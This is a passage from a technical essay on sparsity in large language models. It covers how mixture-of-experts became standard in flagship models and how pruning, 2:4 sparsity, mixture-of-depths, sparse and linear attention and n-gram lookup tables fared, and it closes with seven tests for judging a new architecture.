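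Muse Spark Open takes the same trade much further. Meta says the model runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its active weights take up 42 GB. One of these machines reads 1.2 TB per second, so it would read those weights in about 35 milliseconds, allowing at most 29 tokens per second. A dense model of 816 billion parameters would need 0.68 seconds per token at the same precision and read speed. Few people own two such machines, but a sparse model can suit a single user very well if they have enough memory.

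Large dense models have become rare, and Raschka's gallery shows none for October or November 2026. In 2025 the Canadian company Cohere released Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, and a Swiss public project released Apertus, a dense model with 70 billion.

### What outsiders know about closed models

Companies sometimes disclose details of a model's design without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives that model's total size. Google has confirmed that Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI has confirmed the same of gpt-oss, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have described the architecture of its flagship models.

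Nvidia's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* makes the strongest general claim, that nearly all leading frontier models have used experts since early 2025. Nvidia supplies chips to many of the laboratories that build these models and may well know more than it can publish. However, the page gives evidence only for open models, noting that the ten highest-rated ones on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard at the time were all sparse. It also advertises a system that Nvidia sells for running such models.

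Price and speed don't show whether a model is sparse either, because a fast, cheap model could be sparse, small and dense, or sold at a low margin. We can reasonably say that sparse designs are the norm among the largest models with public architectures, and that at least one leading closed laboratory uses them. It is a fair guess that the others do too. No public evidence supports a particular size or active share for Claude or for OpenAI's current GPT models.

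### Why it happened then

DeepSeek's influence is easiest to see in the details of later models. SemiAnalysis lists GLM-5.2 as having 256 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight routed experts running per token, 2,048 hidden units in each expert, and three dense layers at the start. DeepSeek-V3 has the same numbers. Mistral Large 3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, according to the specification site ApX, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives the same dimensions for V3. Mistral's experts are twice as large as V3's, but it has half as many and runs half as many per token, so the routed part of each layer stores and uses the same number of weights as V3's. *Motif 3* adopts V3's compressed attention and its method of predicting several tokens at once.

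This is good evidence that developers copied a recipe, but weaker evidence that V3 led them to use experts in the first place. Llama 4 and Qwen3 came out too soon after V3 for it to have prompted that choice, and Alibaba had already released smaller sparse models in 2024. V3 is more likely to have influenced the choice at Z.ai and Mistral AI, whose sparse flagships came later.

Nvidia mainly credits its own hardware for the spread of sparse models. Its GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs with links fast enough to spread a model's experts across all of them, while the fast links on the older H200 connect only eight. Nvidia claims that sparse models run ten times as fast on the new system, but that system also has newer chips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links. Nvidia also reports a smaller gain for one customer, whose cost per million tokens fell from 20 cents to 10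 on the newer chips and then to 5 with a 4-bit number format.

Nvidia states on another page that the cost of serving Qwen3.8 tracks its active parameters, not its 2.4 trillion total. That is roughly right only for a company with enough users to keep every expert busy. The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that fast links led to the switch to sparse models, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 on GPUs with slow links. Meituan trained and deployed LongCat-2.0 on chips from companies other than Nvidia, although it also used tightly linked clusters. Fast links probably made the trillion-parameter models of 2026 cheaper to serve, but they can't have been a precondition for the switch.

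Models that reason at length generate many tokens, which strengthens the case for using little compute on each one. Qwen3.8 always reasons in text before it answers, and Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for that. A dense model of the same total size would do about 25 times as much arithmetic per token, leaving aside attention. Qwen had named speed and cost as benefits of its design that February, in an announcement quoted in *Qwen3.5* (Willison, 2026). But several of the first sparse flagships didn't reason at length when they were released. Llama 4 didn't, LMSYS calls LongCat-Flash a "non-thinking" model, and Mistral Large 3 debuted among the non-reasoning models on a public leaderboard. Long reasoning gave developers an incentive to keep using mixture-of-experts models, and perhaps to plan for them, but it doesn't explain all of the early switches.

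Software had also improved enough that Meta could release Muse Spark Open with support in seven widely used programs for running models. *OLMoE* and other papers had described the training of sparse models in enough detail that a newcomer could work from their results. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a project backed by the Korean government, describes starting with a fixed budget of 512 GPUs for about 70 days and using established scaling principles for sparse models to choose a design with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Sparse models are still awkward to serve, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) judges that developers who choose mixture-of-experts models give up convenience but not accuracy.

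None of the four triggers explains the timing by itself. The explanation that fits most cases is that dense flagship models had become very expensive by 2024, and reliable methods for training sparse ones were public by the end of that year. Meta and Alibaba seem to have acted on the expense before DeepSeek provided the best demonstration of those methods. The companies that followed had the same motive and could also rely on the published methods.

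## Other forms of sparsity and how they fared

Choosing among experts is one way to leave part of a network idle. Researchers have also removed individual weights, varied the amount of computation per token, limited attention to part of the earlier text, and stored parameters in lookup tables. Some of these methods are now in flagship models, while others are barely used. The difference depends partly on whether a method keeps the large matrix multiplications that chips do fastest, whether developers can add it without changing the rest of the model, and whether its gain persists at scale.

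### Pruned weights and winning tickets

Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. By 2018 researchers could remove over 90% of the weights from some trained networks without losing accuracy. But when they trained a network from scratch with the same weights removed, it did worse.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, pruned its smallest weights and reset the surviving ones to their original random values. The smaller network then learned as fast as the full one and was as accurate. They called such a network a winning ticket, and proposed that every dense network contains one from the start. On handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With fresh random weights, the same structure took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest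 loss, so the starting values mattered as well as the structure.

If developers could identify a winning ticket early, they could train a small network instead of the large one. The method didn't allow that, because it found tickets by training the full network first, usually several times.

*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) repeated the experiment on a translation transformer and on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but couldn't reproduce the effect. Networks pruned during training always beat networks trained from scratch with the same weights missing, and the difference grew as the researchers removed more weights. Across about 4,000 experiments, removing the smallest weights worked about as well as much more complicated methods. With 80% of its weights removed, ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the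 full network. Pruning could therefore compress a finished network of realistic size, but it hadn't reduced the compute needed to train one.

### Why 90% zeros need not make a chip faster

A network with 90% of its weights at zero needs only a tenth of the multiplications. But a modern GPU gets most of its speed from matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered zeros rarely fill a block. If 90% of the weights are zero at random, the chance that a 4 × 4 block contains only zeros is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. For a 16 × 16 block it is about two in a trillion, so the matrix units have to process nearly every block in full.

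The alternative is to skip the removed weights and process the rest on the chip's general-purpose units, which are much slower. On Nvidia's A100, these units can do 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit inputs, while the matrix units can do 156 trillion at slightly lower precision (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021, *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*). Removing 90% of the weights would therefore cut the running time by only 20%, because the remaining tenth of the work would run at an eighth of the speed.

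Even that assumes a program that runs at full speed. A real program has to store the position of every surviving weight, which can take 16 bits or more for an 8-bit weight, and read its inputs from scattered places in memory. *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (Gale, Zaharia and colleagues, 2020) describes programs written specifically for pruned networks, which reached at most 27% of an older GPU's theoretical speed. At that rate, the pruned multiplication in the A100 example would take three times as long as a dense one running at full speed.

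Some published results look better. On one test problem, the programs by Gale, Zaharia and colleagues became faster than dense multiplication once 71% of the weights were zero, while Nvidia's own library needed about 98%. The test used 32-bit arithmetic, which the older GPU's matrix units don't support, so neither program could use them. On complete networks the speedup was 1.2 to 2.1 times. *SparseRT* (2020) reported an average speedup of 3.4 times for single multiplications at 90% zeros, using code tailored to pruned networks. *The Sparsity Roofline* (2023) reported that pruning 87.5% of the weights in small image models cut the arithmetic to an eighth, but that the speedup reached only about 1.5 times before accuracy suffered. The hardware-lottery argument fits pruning much better than it fits expert layers.

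### Two zeros in every four

Starting with the A100, Nvidia changed the matrix units in its chips to support a sparsity pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two, each with a 2-bit position that it uses to pick out the matching input. Four 16-bit weights then take 36 bits instead of 64, and the peak speed doubles.

Mishra and colleagues pruned a trained network to this pattern, then repeated the entire training run with the zeros fixed. The networks kept their accuracy on a wide range of tasks. But this method doubles the compute needed for training, which is hard to justify for a large language model, and the speedup can never exceed a factor of two. The speedup also depends on large batches. *SpenseGPT* (2026) measured multiplications from a 32-billion-parameter model on a recent Nvidia GPU and found little speedup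 for small batches, and sometimes a slowdown.

Language models lose much of their accuracy after 2:4 pruning without full retraining. Chi, Zou and Wei report in *SlideSparse* that the pruning cut a Qwen3 model's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%.

Developers can also shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is easier than pruning. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared this method with 2:4 pruning on two 8-billion-parameter models. An 8-bit model pruned to 2:4 takes five bits per original weight, four for the values and one for the positions, so the fair comparison is with a dense 5-bit model. Whenever the chip supported a lower precision, using it was faster and more accurate than pruning. Pruning helped only at the lowest precision available, where it sped up the main matrix multiplications by 1.3 to 1.7 times. The pruned model that kept its math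 scores needed retraining on 13 billion tokens.

vLLM and another popular open-source tool, LLM Compressor, removed their support for 2:4 in 2026 because few people used it. Nvidia is still investing in it. Its new Rubin GPU can apply the pattern to the scores that attention produces while the model runs, as Nvidia describes. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company says that most models need no retraining for this and that users can switch it on with a flag. Qin's tests partly support the idea. Keeping the two highest of every four attention scores sometimes improved retrieval from long texts, but it never improved reasoning.

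### Letting the network decide when to stop

Pruning removes the same weights for every input. Other work tried to give hard inputs more computation than easy ones, which top-k routing doesn't do.

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a recurrent network repeat its step on the same input a variable number of times. After each repetition, a stopping unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops when the sum of these numbers reaches 0.99. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after the third repetition and averages its three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with the last weight reduced so that the total is 1. Because the result is a weighted average, gradient descent can train the stopping unit without the noisy estimates that hard gates need.

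A network trained only for accuracy would repeat as many times as it could, so Graves added a penalty for time. The penalty for each input is the number of repetitions plus the last weight (a total of 3.2 here), multiplied by a constant that the designer sets. The results were quite sensitive to that constant.

The method worked very well on artificial problems. One task was to decide whether a list of up to 64 values contained an odd number of ones. An ordinary network got nearly 40% of these wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, while the adaptive network got less than 5% wrong if the time penalty was low. On text from Wikipedia, the adaptive network spent more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as after a space, but this hardly improved its predictions.

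### Skipping layers

In a transformer, the obvious equivalent is early exit, in which an easy token leaves the network before the last layer. But a token that leaves after layer 10 has no entries in the KV cache from layer 11 on, so later tokens that reach those layers can't attend to it there. Tokens in one batch also finish at different times, so some of the chip's capacity goes unused unless the software schedules other work there.

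Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, avoided the second problem by fixing the total in advance. A router scores every token in a text, and only the highest-scoring tokens go through the layer's attention and feed-forward block. The rest skip the block unchanged. In the best version, every second layer processed 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. Not counting the comparisons between tokens, such a model does about 56% of the usual arithmetic. A token can also skip a middle layer and rejoin later, which early exit doesn't allow.

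With the same training compute as ordinary transformers, these models improved the training objective by up to 1.5%. A smaller one could match the best ordinary transformer with about half the computation per forward pass. Raposo and colleagues tuned the design with only 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per model, so these results are weak evidence about flagship models.

The method can move computation from easy tokens to hard ones within a text, but because the total is fixed, every text of 2,048 tokens gets the same amount in training, however difficult it is. The choice of tokens also depends on later tokens, as it does when experts pick their own, and those don't exist yet when a model is generating text. So the researchers trained a small extra network to predict the choice from the current token alone, and it was soon right 99% of the time.

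No flagship model of 2025 or 2026 is known to use mixture-of-depths. Work on variable depth continues in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) is about varying the number of loops when such a model serves users.

### Experts that do nothing

Zero-computation experts are the version used in a very large model, Meituan's LongCat-Flash. The model's router picks a fixed number of experts for each token, but some of them may do no computation. Li describes this as separating the choice of expert from the choice of how much to compute.

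The smaller LongCat-Flash-Lite has 256 ordinary experts and 128 idle ones per layer, and the router sends each token to 12 of them. If it chose evenly, an average of eight of the 12 would be ordinary experts. In practice, a token uses between 2.9 and 4.5 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* shows that a model with idle experts had consistently lower loss than one without them, given the same compute budget.

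This fits easily into an existing sparse model because the ordinary experts still do large multiplications, attention still processes every token in every layer, and the router needs only some extra columns. But the range is narrow, with the most demanding tokens in LongCat-Flash using about 1.7 times as many parameters as the least demanding.

### Has written reasoning taken over?

A reasoning model can vary its computation far more by changing how much text it writes. Writing 50,000 tokens before a 500-token answer takes roughly 100 times as much computation as answering directly. This works with a standard architecture because each extra token is an ordinary pass through the network and can be batched with tokens from other users' requests. Each new token can also build on the previous ones.

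The need to discourage excess computation has also carried over. Graves added a time penalty to keep his network from computing for too long, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a penalty on tokens as part of controlling the model's reasoning effort.

Long reasoning therefore seems to have taken over the job of giving hard problems more compute. This is an inference from how the methods work, and a fair test would compare them at equal total compute. Long reasoning doesn't reduce the compute used on easy tokens. The "America" after "the United States of" still goes through every layer, even in the middle of a long chain of reasoning. Idle experts reduce the compute used on such tokens. Speculative decoding reduces the time they take, but not the arithmetic. A small network drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, so an easy run of words needs fewer passes through the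 full model. DeepSeek's version drafts five tokens at a time, and the number checked depends on its confidence in them.

### Attention that reads part of the text

In ordinary attention, each token attends to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019) avoided this by limiting each token to a fixed pattern of earlier positions. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a token might attend to the latest 100 and every hundredth one before those, about 200 in all. Information from any earlier position can still reach it in two steps. The model set records on several image and text datasets.

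GPT-3, released in 2020, was a dense model, but every other layer used a related pattern in which each token attended only to a band of nearby ones. The saving can't have been large. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, comparing tokens in a model with GPT-3's width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens takes only about 1.4% as much computation as the rest of the model. With a million tokens, it would take nearly seven times as much as the rest. Sparse attention became close to a necessity once models had to read whole code repositories.

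DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025, learns which earlier tokens to attend to. A small component called the indexer scores all earlier tokens with little compute, and full attention then runs only on the 2,048 with the highest scores. This is top-k routing with earlier tokens in place of experts. DeepSeek added it to a finished model by training it further.

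V4.1-Flash instead used sparse attention throughout training. Each token attends to a window of recent text and 512 entries from the rest. At a million tokens, the indexer itself requires a lot of computation, so layers share its results. In the second half of the network, one layer scores the entire text and passes on a shortlist, for example 2,048 blocks of eight positions. Later layers select their 512 entries from those 16,384 positions or reuse an earlier layer's selection. When the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter, with low-precision operations counted at less than full weight.

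The model's main cache takes only 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 GB for a million tokens, because it is shared between layers, compressed and stored in 4-bit numbers. Reading fewer entries saves time but not memory, since all of them still have to be in memory. Meituan adopted the idea of sharing the search across layers in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026).

### Tables in place of experts

The n-gram embeddings in LongCat-2.0 belong to a wider family of lookup memories, large tables from which each token reads only a few rows. Finding the right rows quickly is difficult. Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook solved this in 2019 with product keys. The model splits its query vector into two halves and compares each half with its own list of, say, 1,024 keys. Each pair of keys, one from each list, points to one row, so about 2,000 comparisons are enough to search a million rows. A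 12-layer transformer with one of these memories outperformed an ordinary 24-layer one and ran twice as fast. In 2024 Meta's *Memory Layers at Scale* extended the approach to 128 billion memory parameters. Its models outperformed dense ones that used more than twice the compute, most clearly on factual questions.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced DeepSeek's Engram, which drops the learned search. It uses a hash function, a fixed formula, to turn the last few tokens (an n-gram) into row numbers. Different phrases can land on the same row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so a gate compares the retrieved vector with the model's current state and scales the vector down when the two match poorly. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that this gate tends to open for multi-word names and set phrases.

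In V4.1-Flash, Engram looks up the latest two, three and four tokens, using eight hash functions for each length. Each function has its own table of about 16 million rows, and each row holds 256 numbers:

3 × 8 × 16 million × 256 ≈ 98 billion parameters

The model has two such modules, with 196 billion parameters in total, plus 552 billion in the rest of the network. For each token, it reads 24 rows per module, or about 12,000 numbers altogether.

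The row numbers depend only on the text, so a server can work them out before the network starts. It can keep the tables in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a GPU's, and fetch the rows while the first layer is running. Experts can't be fetched this early, because the router needs the previous layer's output to choose them. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping the tables in a shared pool of memory.

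The harder question is whether a table works better than using the same parameters for more experts. Engram's developers noted that an earlier n-gram method had produced no meaningful gain in sparse models, even when its parameters were added on top of the existing ones. Meituan directly compared LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31.4 of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram tables, with a version that used those parameters for experts instead. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the tables worked better.

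That may depend on size. In the four models below, the share in tables falls as the total rises.

| Model | Total parameters, with tables | In n-gram tables | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 68.5 billion | 31.4 billion | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion | 51 billion | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 196 billion | 26% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 135 billion | 8% |

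Four models from three companies are too few to establish a trend. If there is one, a plausible reason is that a table of short phrases adds less and less once it covers the common ones, whereas an expert's output can depend on the whole context.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Large matrix multiplications | Changes to the rest of the model | Gain at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert routing | Kept, inside each expert | None to attention, but the chips have to exchange tokens | Large, in most flagships |
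| Scattered pruning | Lost | None | Good compression, little speed |
| 2:4 pruning | Kept, on chips that support it | Long retraining | At most twofold, usually less |
| Mixture-of-depths | Kept, with fewer tokens | Affects attention, and writing needs a predictor | Shown only in small models |
| Zero-computation experts | Kept | None in a model that already has experts | Used at 560 billion parameters |
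| Sparse attention | Partly kept, with special software | New attention layers and further training | Grows with the length of the text |
| Lookup memory | Hardly uses any | Added beside existing layers | Used in several large models, best share unclear |

A sparse method can work while doing almost no matrix multiplication of its own if it leaves the network's existing multiplications intact, as lookup memories do. Scattered pruning breaks those multiplications up, and no later change to training could make up for that.

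The three questions also leave out whether developers had a pressing reason to use a method. Product keys met most of the conditions in 2019, and GPT-3 already used sparse attention in 2020, but neither method spread widely until developers had such a reason. They needed sparse attention to handle very long texts, and they probably turned to memories because of the price of GPU memory once models had grown to hundreds of billions of parameters. By then they were already building sparse models, so they added both methods to their experts without having to choose.

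## Judging a new architecture from early evidence

Most flagship models came to use mixture-of-experts layers, while several rival forms of sparsity faded or went unused for years. For a long time the public evidence did not clearly favor any one approach, so whether a careful observer could have predicted this outcome depends heavily on the date.

### Four dates and four forecasts

In January 2017, the evidence for mixture-of-experts came from one Google paper, in which mixture-of-experts networks outperformed recurrent networks of similar compute by a wide margin on a large cluster. That was enough reason to expect Google to keep developing the idea, but not to expect it to become standard. Google returned to it in 2020, in a different kind of network, and the rest of the field mostly followed in 2025. Adaptive computation time and learned block-dropping were about as promising in 2017,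 but neither became common in large models.

By January 2021, the Switch Transformer had matched a dense model's quality in a seventh of the training time on the same chips. A reasonable observer would have forecast a sparse flagship from Google within a year or two. Google built the sparse model GLaM that year, but its next flagship, PaLM, was dense. It first confirmed using mixture-of-experts in a leading product with Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Product-key memories also looked good in 2021, but developers hardly used them for years.

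By February 2022, Meta had confirmed that experts helped, but both Meta and DeepMind had found that the advantage shrank as models grew. The natural forecast was that experts would suit small and medium models and matter little at the frontier. That forecast looked right for almost three years, while most open flagship models stayed dense, but it turned out to be wrong. An observer that winter might well have preferred 2:4 pruning, which kept accuracy and had support built into Nvidia's chips, but hardly anyone ended up using it.

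When Mixtral came out in December 2023, outsiders could finally run a good sparse model on two GPUs. Observers could fairly have predicted that many developers would release sparse models within two years, and they did. Most soon chose many small experts over Mixtral's eight large ones, although a prediction that they would copy Mixtral's layout would have seemed just as safe.

### More than 40 changes in one codebase

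Published gains often fail to carry over to other people's models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) asked why developers were still using a nearly unchanged transformer after more than three years of proposed improvements. They implemented over 40 variants in one codebase and trained each on 34 billion tokens, with the same training settings in almost every case. They then fine-tuned the models on language understanding, summarization and factual questions, and trained each variant separately on translation. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement.

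| Change | Parameters | Final loss | SuperGLUE score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223 million | 1.838 | 71.7 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward block | 223 million | 1.789 | 76.0 | 3.53 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 million | 1.785 | 74.6 | 3.20 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 1.758 | 75.4 | 3.18 |
| Product-key memory | 421 million | 1.798 | 75.2 | 0.25 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 1.863 | 73.7 | 3.09 |

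The Switch Transformer had the lowest loss of all the variants. SwiGLU, a small change to the feed-forward block that adds no parameters, did almost as well as the older mixture-of-experts model on loss and better than both sparse models on SuperGLUE. No one could have predicted from this table alone that experts would change how the largest models are built while SwiGLU would become a routine detail.

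Product-key memory nearly matched the mixture-of-experts models on quality but ran at a fourteenth of the baseline's speed. Narang and colleagues attributed its enormous operation count to their inefficient implementation, so its slowness is not evidence against the idea itself.

The result for expert layers was also less independent than it looks. The changes that helped tended to be small, to add parameters or computation, or to come from the codebase used for the comparison. Expert layers fit the last two descriptions, and Fedus and Shazeer had worked on both the Switch Transformer and the comparison.

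Fixed settings can put a new design at a disadvantage, so the team tried 25 configurations of one poor performer, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and the best still had a higher loss than the ordinary transformer (2.265 against 2.182).

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer changes in a similar way at Tencent, using models with 1.2 billion parameters. They repeated some runs with different random seeds to measure chance variation. After they corrected for testing many changes at once, only two improvements were statistically significant. The larger one added 0.9 points to an average score of 48.3. The change behind the smaller one made training diverge in all three runs at 3 billion parameters.

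The results of even a careful test like this can differ from a developer's own experience. Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers, lowered the average score by 6.1 points, but Moonshot AI built the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on them. Zhao and colleagues tested one variant and did not tune the settings for it, so the difference could come from the variant, the settings or the scale.

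### Which cost to count

A fair comparison gives each architecture the same resources, but researchers measure resources in several ways. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary, Switch and Universal Transformers by parameter count, FLOPs and speed. The Switch Transformer looked worse than the ordinary one when compared by parameter count, but better when compared by FLOPs or speed. The Universal Transformer, which reuses its parameters, looked good by parameter count but poor by FLOPs.

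The measures can differ widely even within one family of models. In one test of an image model that cuts pictures into square patches, widening the patches from 8 to 64 pixels raised the parameter count by 10%, cut the FLOPs by a factor of 84 and made the model 65 times as fast.

Dehghani and colleagues called parameter-matched comparisons unfair to sparse models, but a developer who is short of memory may still need one. Comparing models by FLOPs can also mislead, as Sarkar and colleagues confirmed by training models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The ranking of their models reversed when they measured hardware time instead of FLOPs.

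### Rankings that change with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, scored higher than the ordinary Transformer on SuperGLUE in the "small" versions (66.2 against 65.3) but lower in the "base" versions (70.5 against 74.0).

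For each architecture, the researchers fitted a line to show how much the loss fell as computation grew. The slope was 0.54 for the ordinary transformer, the best of all, and only 0.23 for the Switch Transformer. One badly chosen configuration made the Switch Transformer, a good design, appear to scale poorly. The researchers warn in a footnote that they had scaled up the largest Switch model poorly, and it did have a higher loss than the next one down. The five Switch results in the paper's main table give a slope of about 0.36, or about 0.50 without the largest model.

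Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the value of an improvement depends on scale. They trained recurrent LSTM networks and transformers with up to 29 million parameters and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. But later refinements to the transformer, including changes to its activation function and position encoding, together helped by roughly the same factor at every size.

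Extending those curves to the compute budgets of 2023, tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest experiment, gives a factor of about 350 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% moves the team's estimate of total progress since 2012 from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of published models, had found little sign that such slopes changed over time. The direct measurements are good evidence that small tests can understate a large change in architecture, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

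Gundlach and colleagues took a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts from the literature rather than testing it themselves, and they assumed that it was the same at every scale. The evidence from the scaling studies of 2024 and 2025 is more complicated.

### Seven tests

These studies, together with the history of experts, suggest seven questions to ask about a new architecture:

1. Does it beat a well-tuned baseline of equal cost, with cost measured by whatever limits the developer?
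2. Does it still win in hours on the same chips?
3. Does the advantage hold over several model sizes?
4. Does it hold when training runs are shorter or longer? Dehghani and colleagues point out that a method can reach one level of quality first and never reach the next.
5. Does it suit existing chips and software?
6. Has a group with no stake in the idea reproduced the gain in its own code?
7. Has anyone risked serious money on it?

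The table applies them to the public evidence on experts at each date.

| Test | January 2017 | January 2021 | February 2022 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-cost baseline | Passed, against recurrent networks | Passed | Passed | Passed, though not by Mixtral itself |
| Elapsed time | Passed | Passed | Passed in earlier work | Passed in earlier work |
| Several sizes | Varied the experts, hardly the base model | Mixed | Failed | Failed |
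| Training length | Gap widened over one long run | Little evidence | One very small test, passed | Little evidence |
| Chips and software | Needed a large cluster | Passed on Google's systems | Needed a large cluster | Passed |
| Independent replication | None | None | Passed | Passed |
| Money at stake | None known | None known | None known | Passed |

DeepMind measured a real decline across several model sizes, but its main experiment used a single training length and expert size, and later studies did not bear out its forecast. A trend across sizes deserves much less weight if the researchers tested only one setting for everything else.

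The money test was never wrong, but it came so late that someone who waited for it would have ignored mixture-of-experts for almost seven years. The tests also don't clearly distinguish architectures that succeed from those that fail. In 2021, 2:4 pruning fit existing chips better than mixture-of-experts did, and its weakness appeared mainly in elapsed time.

### A live case: attention that grows linearly

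Linear attention replaces ordinary attention's growing record of earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size, so its total work grows in proportion to the text's length and not to the square of it. Each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer adds the token's key and value to a matrix S and then reads the matrix with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and output = Sₜqₜ

With vectors of 128 numbers, S has 16,384 entries whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. The drawback is that values stored under similar keys interfere with each other. Suppose the layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 10 under the similar key (0.6, 0.8). The memory is now (11, 8), and a query for the first key returns 11 instead of 5. The "delta rule" in newer versions first reads what the memory already holds under the new key, which is 3, and adds only the missing 7. A query for the new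 key then returns exactly 10, but a query for the first key returns 9.2.

The linear-attention Performer, one of the architectures that Tay and colleagues trained, did badly in early tests at scale. Its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16 between the "base" and "large" versions, while the ordinary transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. They advised caution before committing to an expensive training run with a design that drastically changes attention.

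The Chinese company MiniMax took that risk. It used linear attention in MiniMax-Text-01 and then in a reasoning model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the reasoning model, which has 456 billion parameters and one layer of ordinary attention after every seven linear ones. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in every layer of its next model, M2.

MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Its small hybrid models had matched ordinary attention on the standard benchmarks, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The company built new measures of that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match ordinary attention, but could not be sure those measures would predict real performance in a still larger model. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding, and the company had not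 yet worked out how to combine it with standard ways of speeding up inference.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives numbers for sliding-window attention, another shortcut that MiniMax rejected, in which some layers attend only to recent text. The numbers illustrate how an ordinary benchmark can fail to reveal the damage.

| Test | Ordinary attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
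| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |

MiniMax wrote that it was still working on efficient attention, but many people took its retreat as proof that the approach had failed. Scholak (2025) objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that the company had not said that. His team was betting on hybrids, so he had an interest in the answer, but MiniMax's statement supports his objection.

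That same week, Moonshot AI reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Kimi Linear* (2025), using a hybrid with a newer design called Kimi Delta Attention. Its abstract claims that the hybrid was the first to outperform ordinary attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. The two companies had tested different forms of linear attention, so both could be right.

Moonshot AI then put far more money behind its claim. Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026, uses the new attention in three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The company said K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but it credited that gain to the combination of linear attention, Attention Residuals, sparser experts and better data. MiniMax chose sparse attention instead for its next model, M3. VentureBeat reported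 the plan in *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) is the technical paper.

Judged by the seven tests, linear attention is roughly where mixture-of-experts was in late 2023. The one difference is that the warning about larger sizes came from a company that had already trained a flagship model with linear attention.

| Test | Linear attention in late 2026 |
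|---|---|
| Equal-cost baseline | Passed by Moonshot AI's account, in a hybrid |
| Elapsed time | Passed only for long texts |
| Several sizes | Failed for older designs, little public evidence for the new one |
| Training length | Little public evidence |
| Chips and software | Improving, but less mature than for ordinary attention |
| Independent replication | Mixed |
| Money at stake | Passed, with one reversal |

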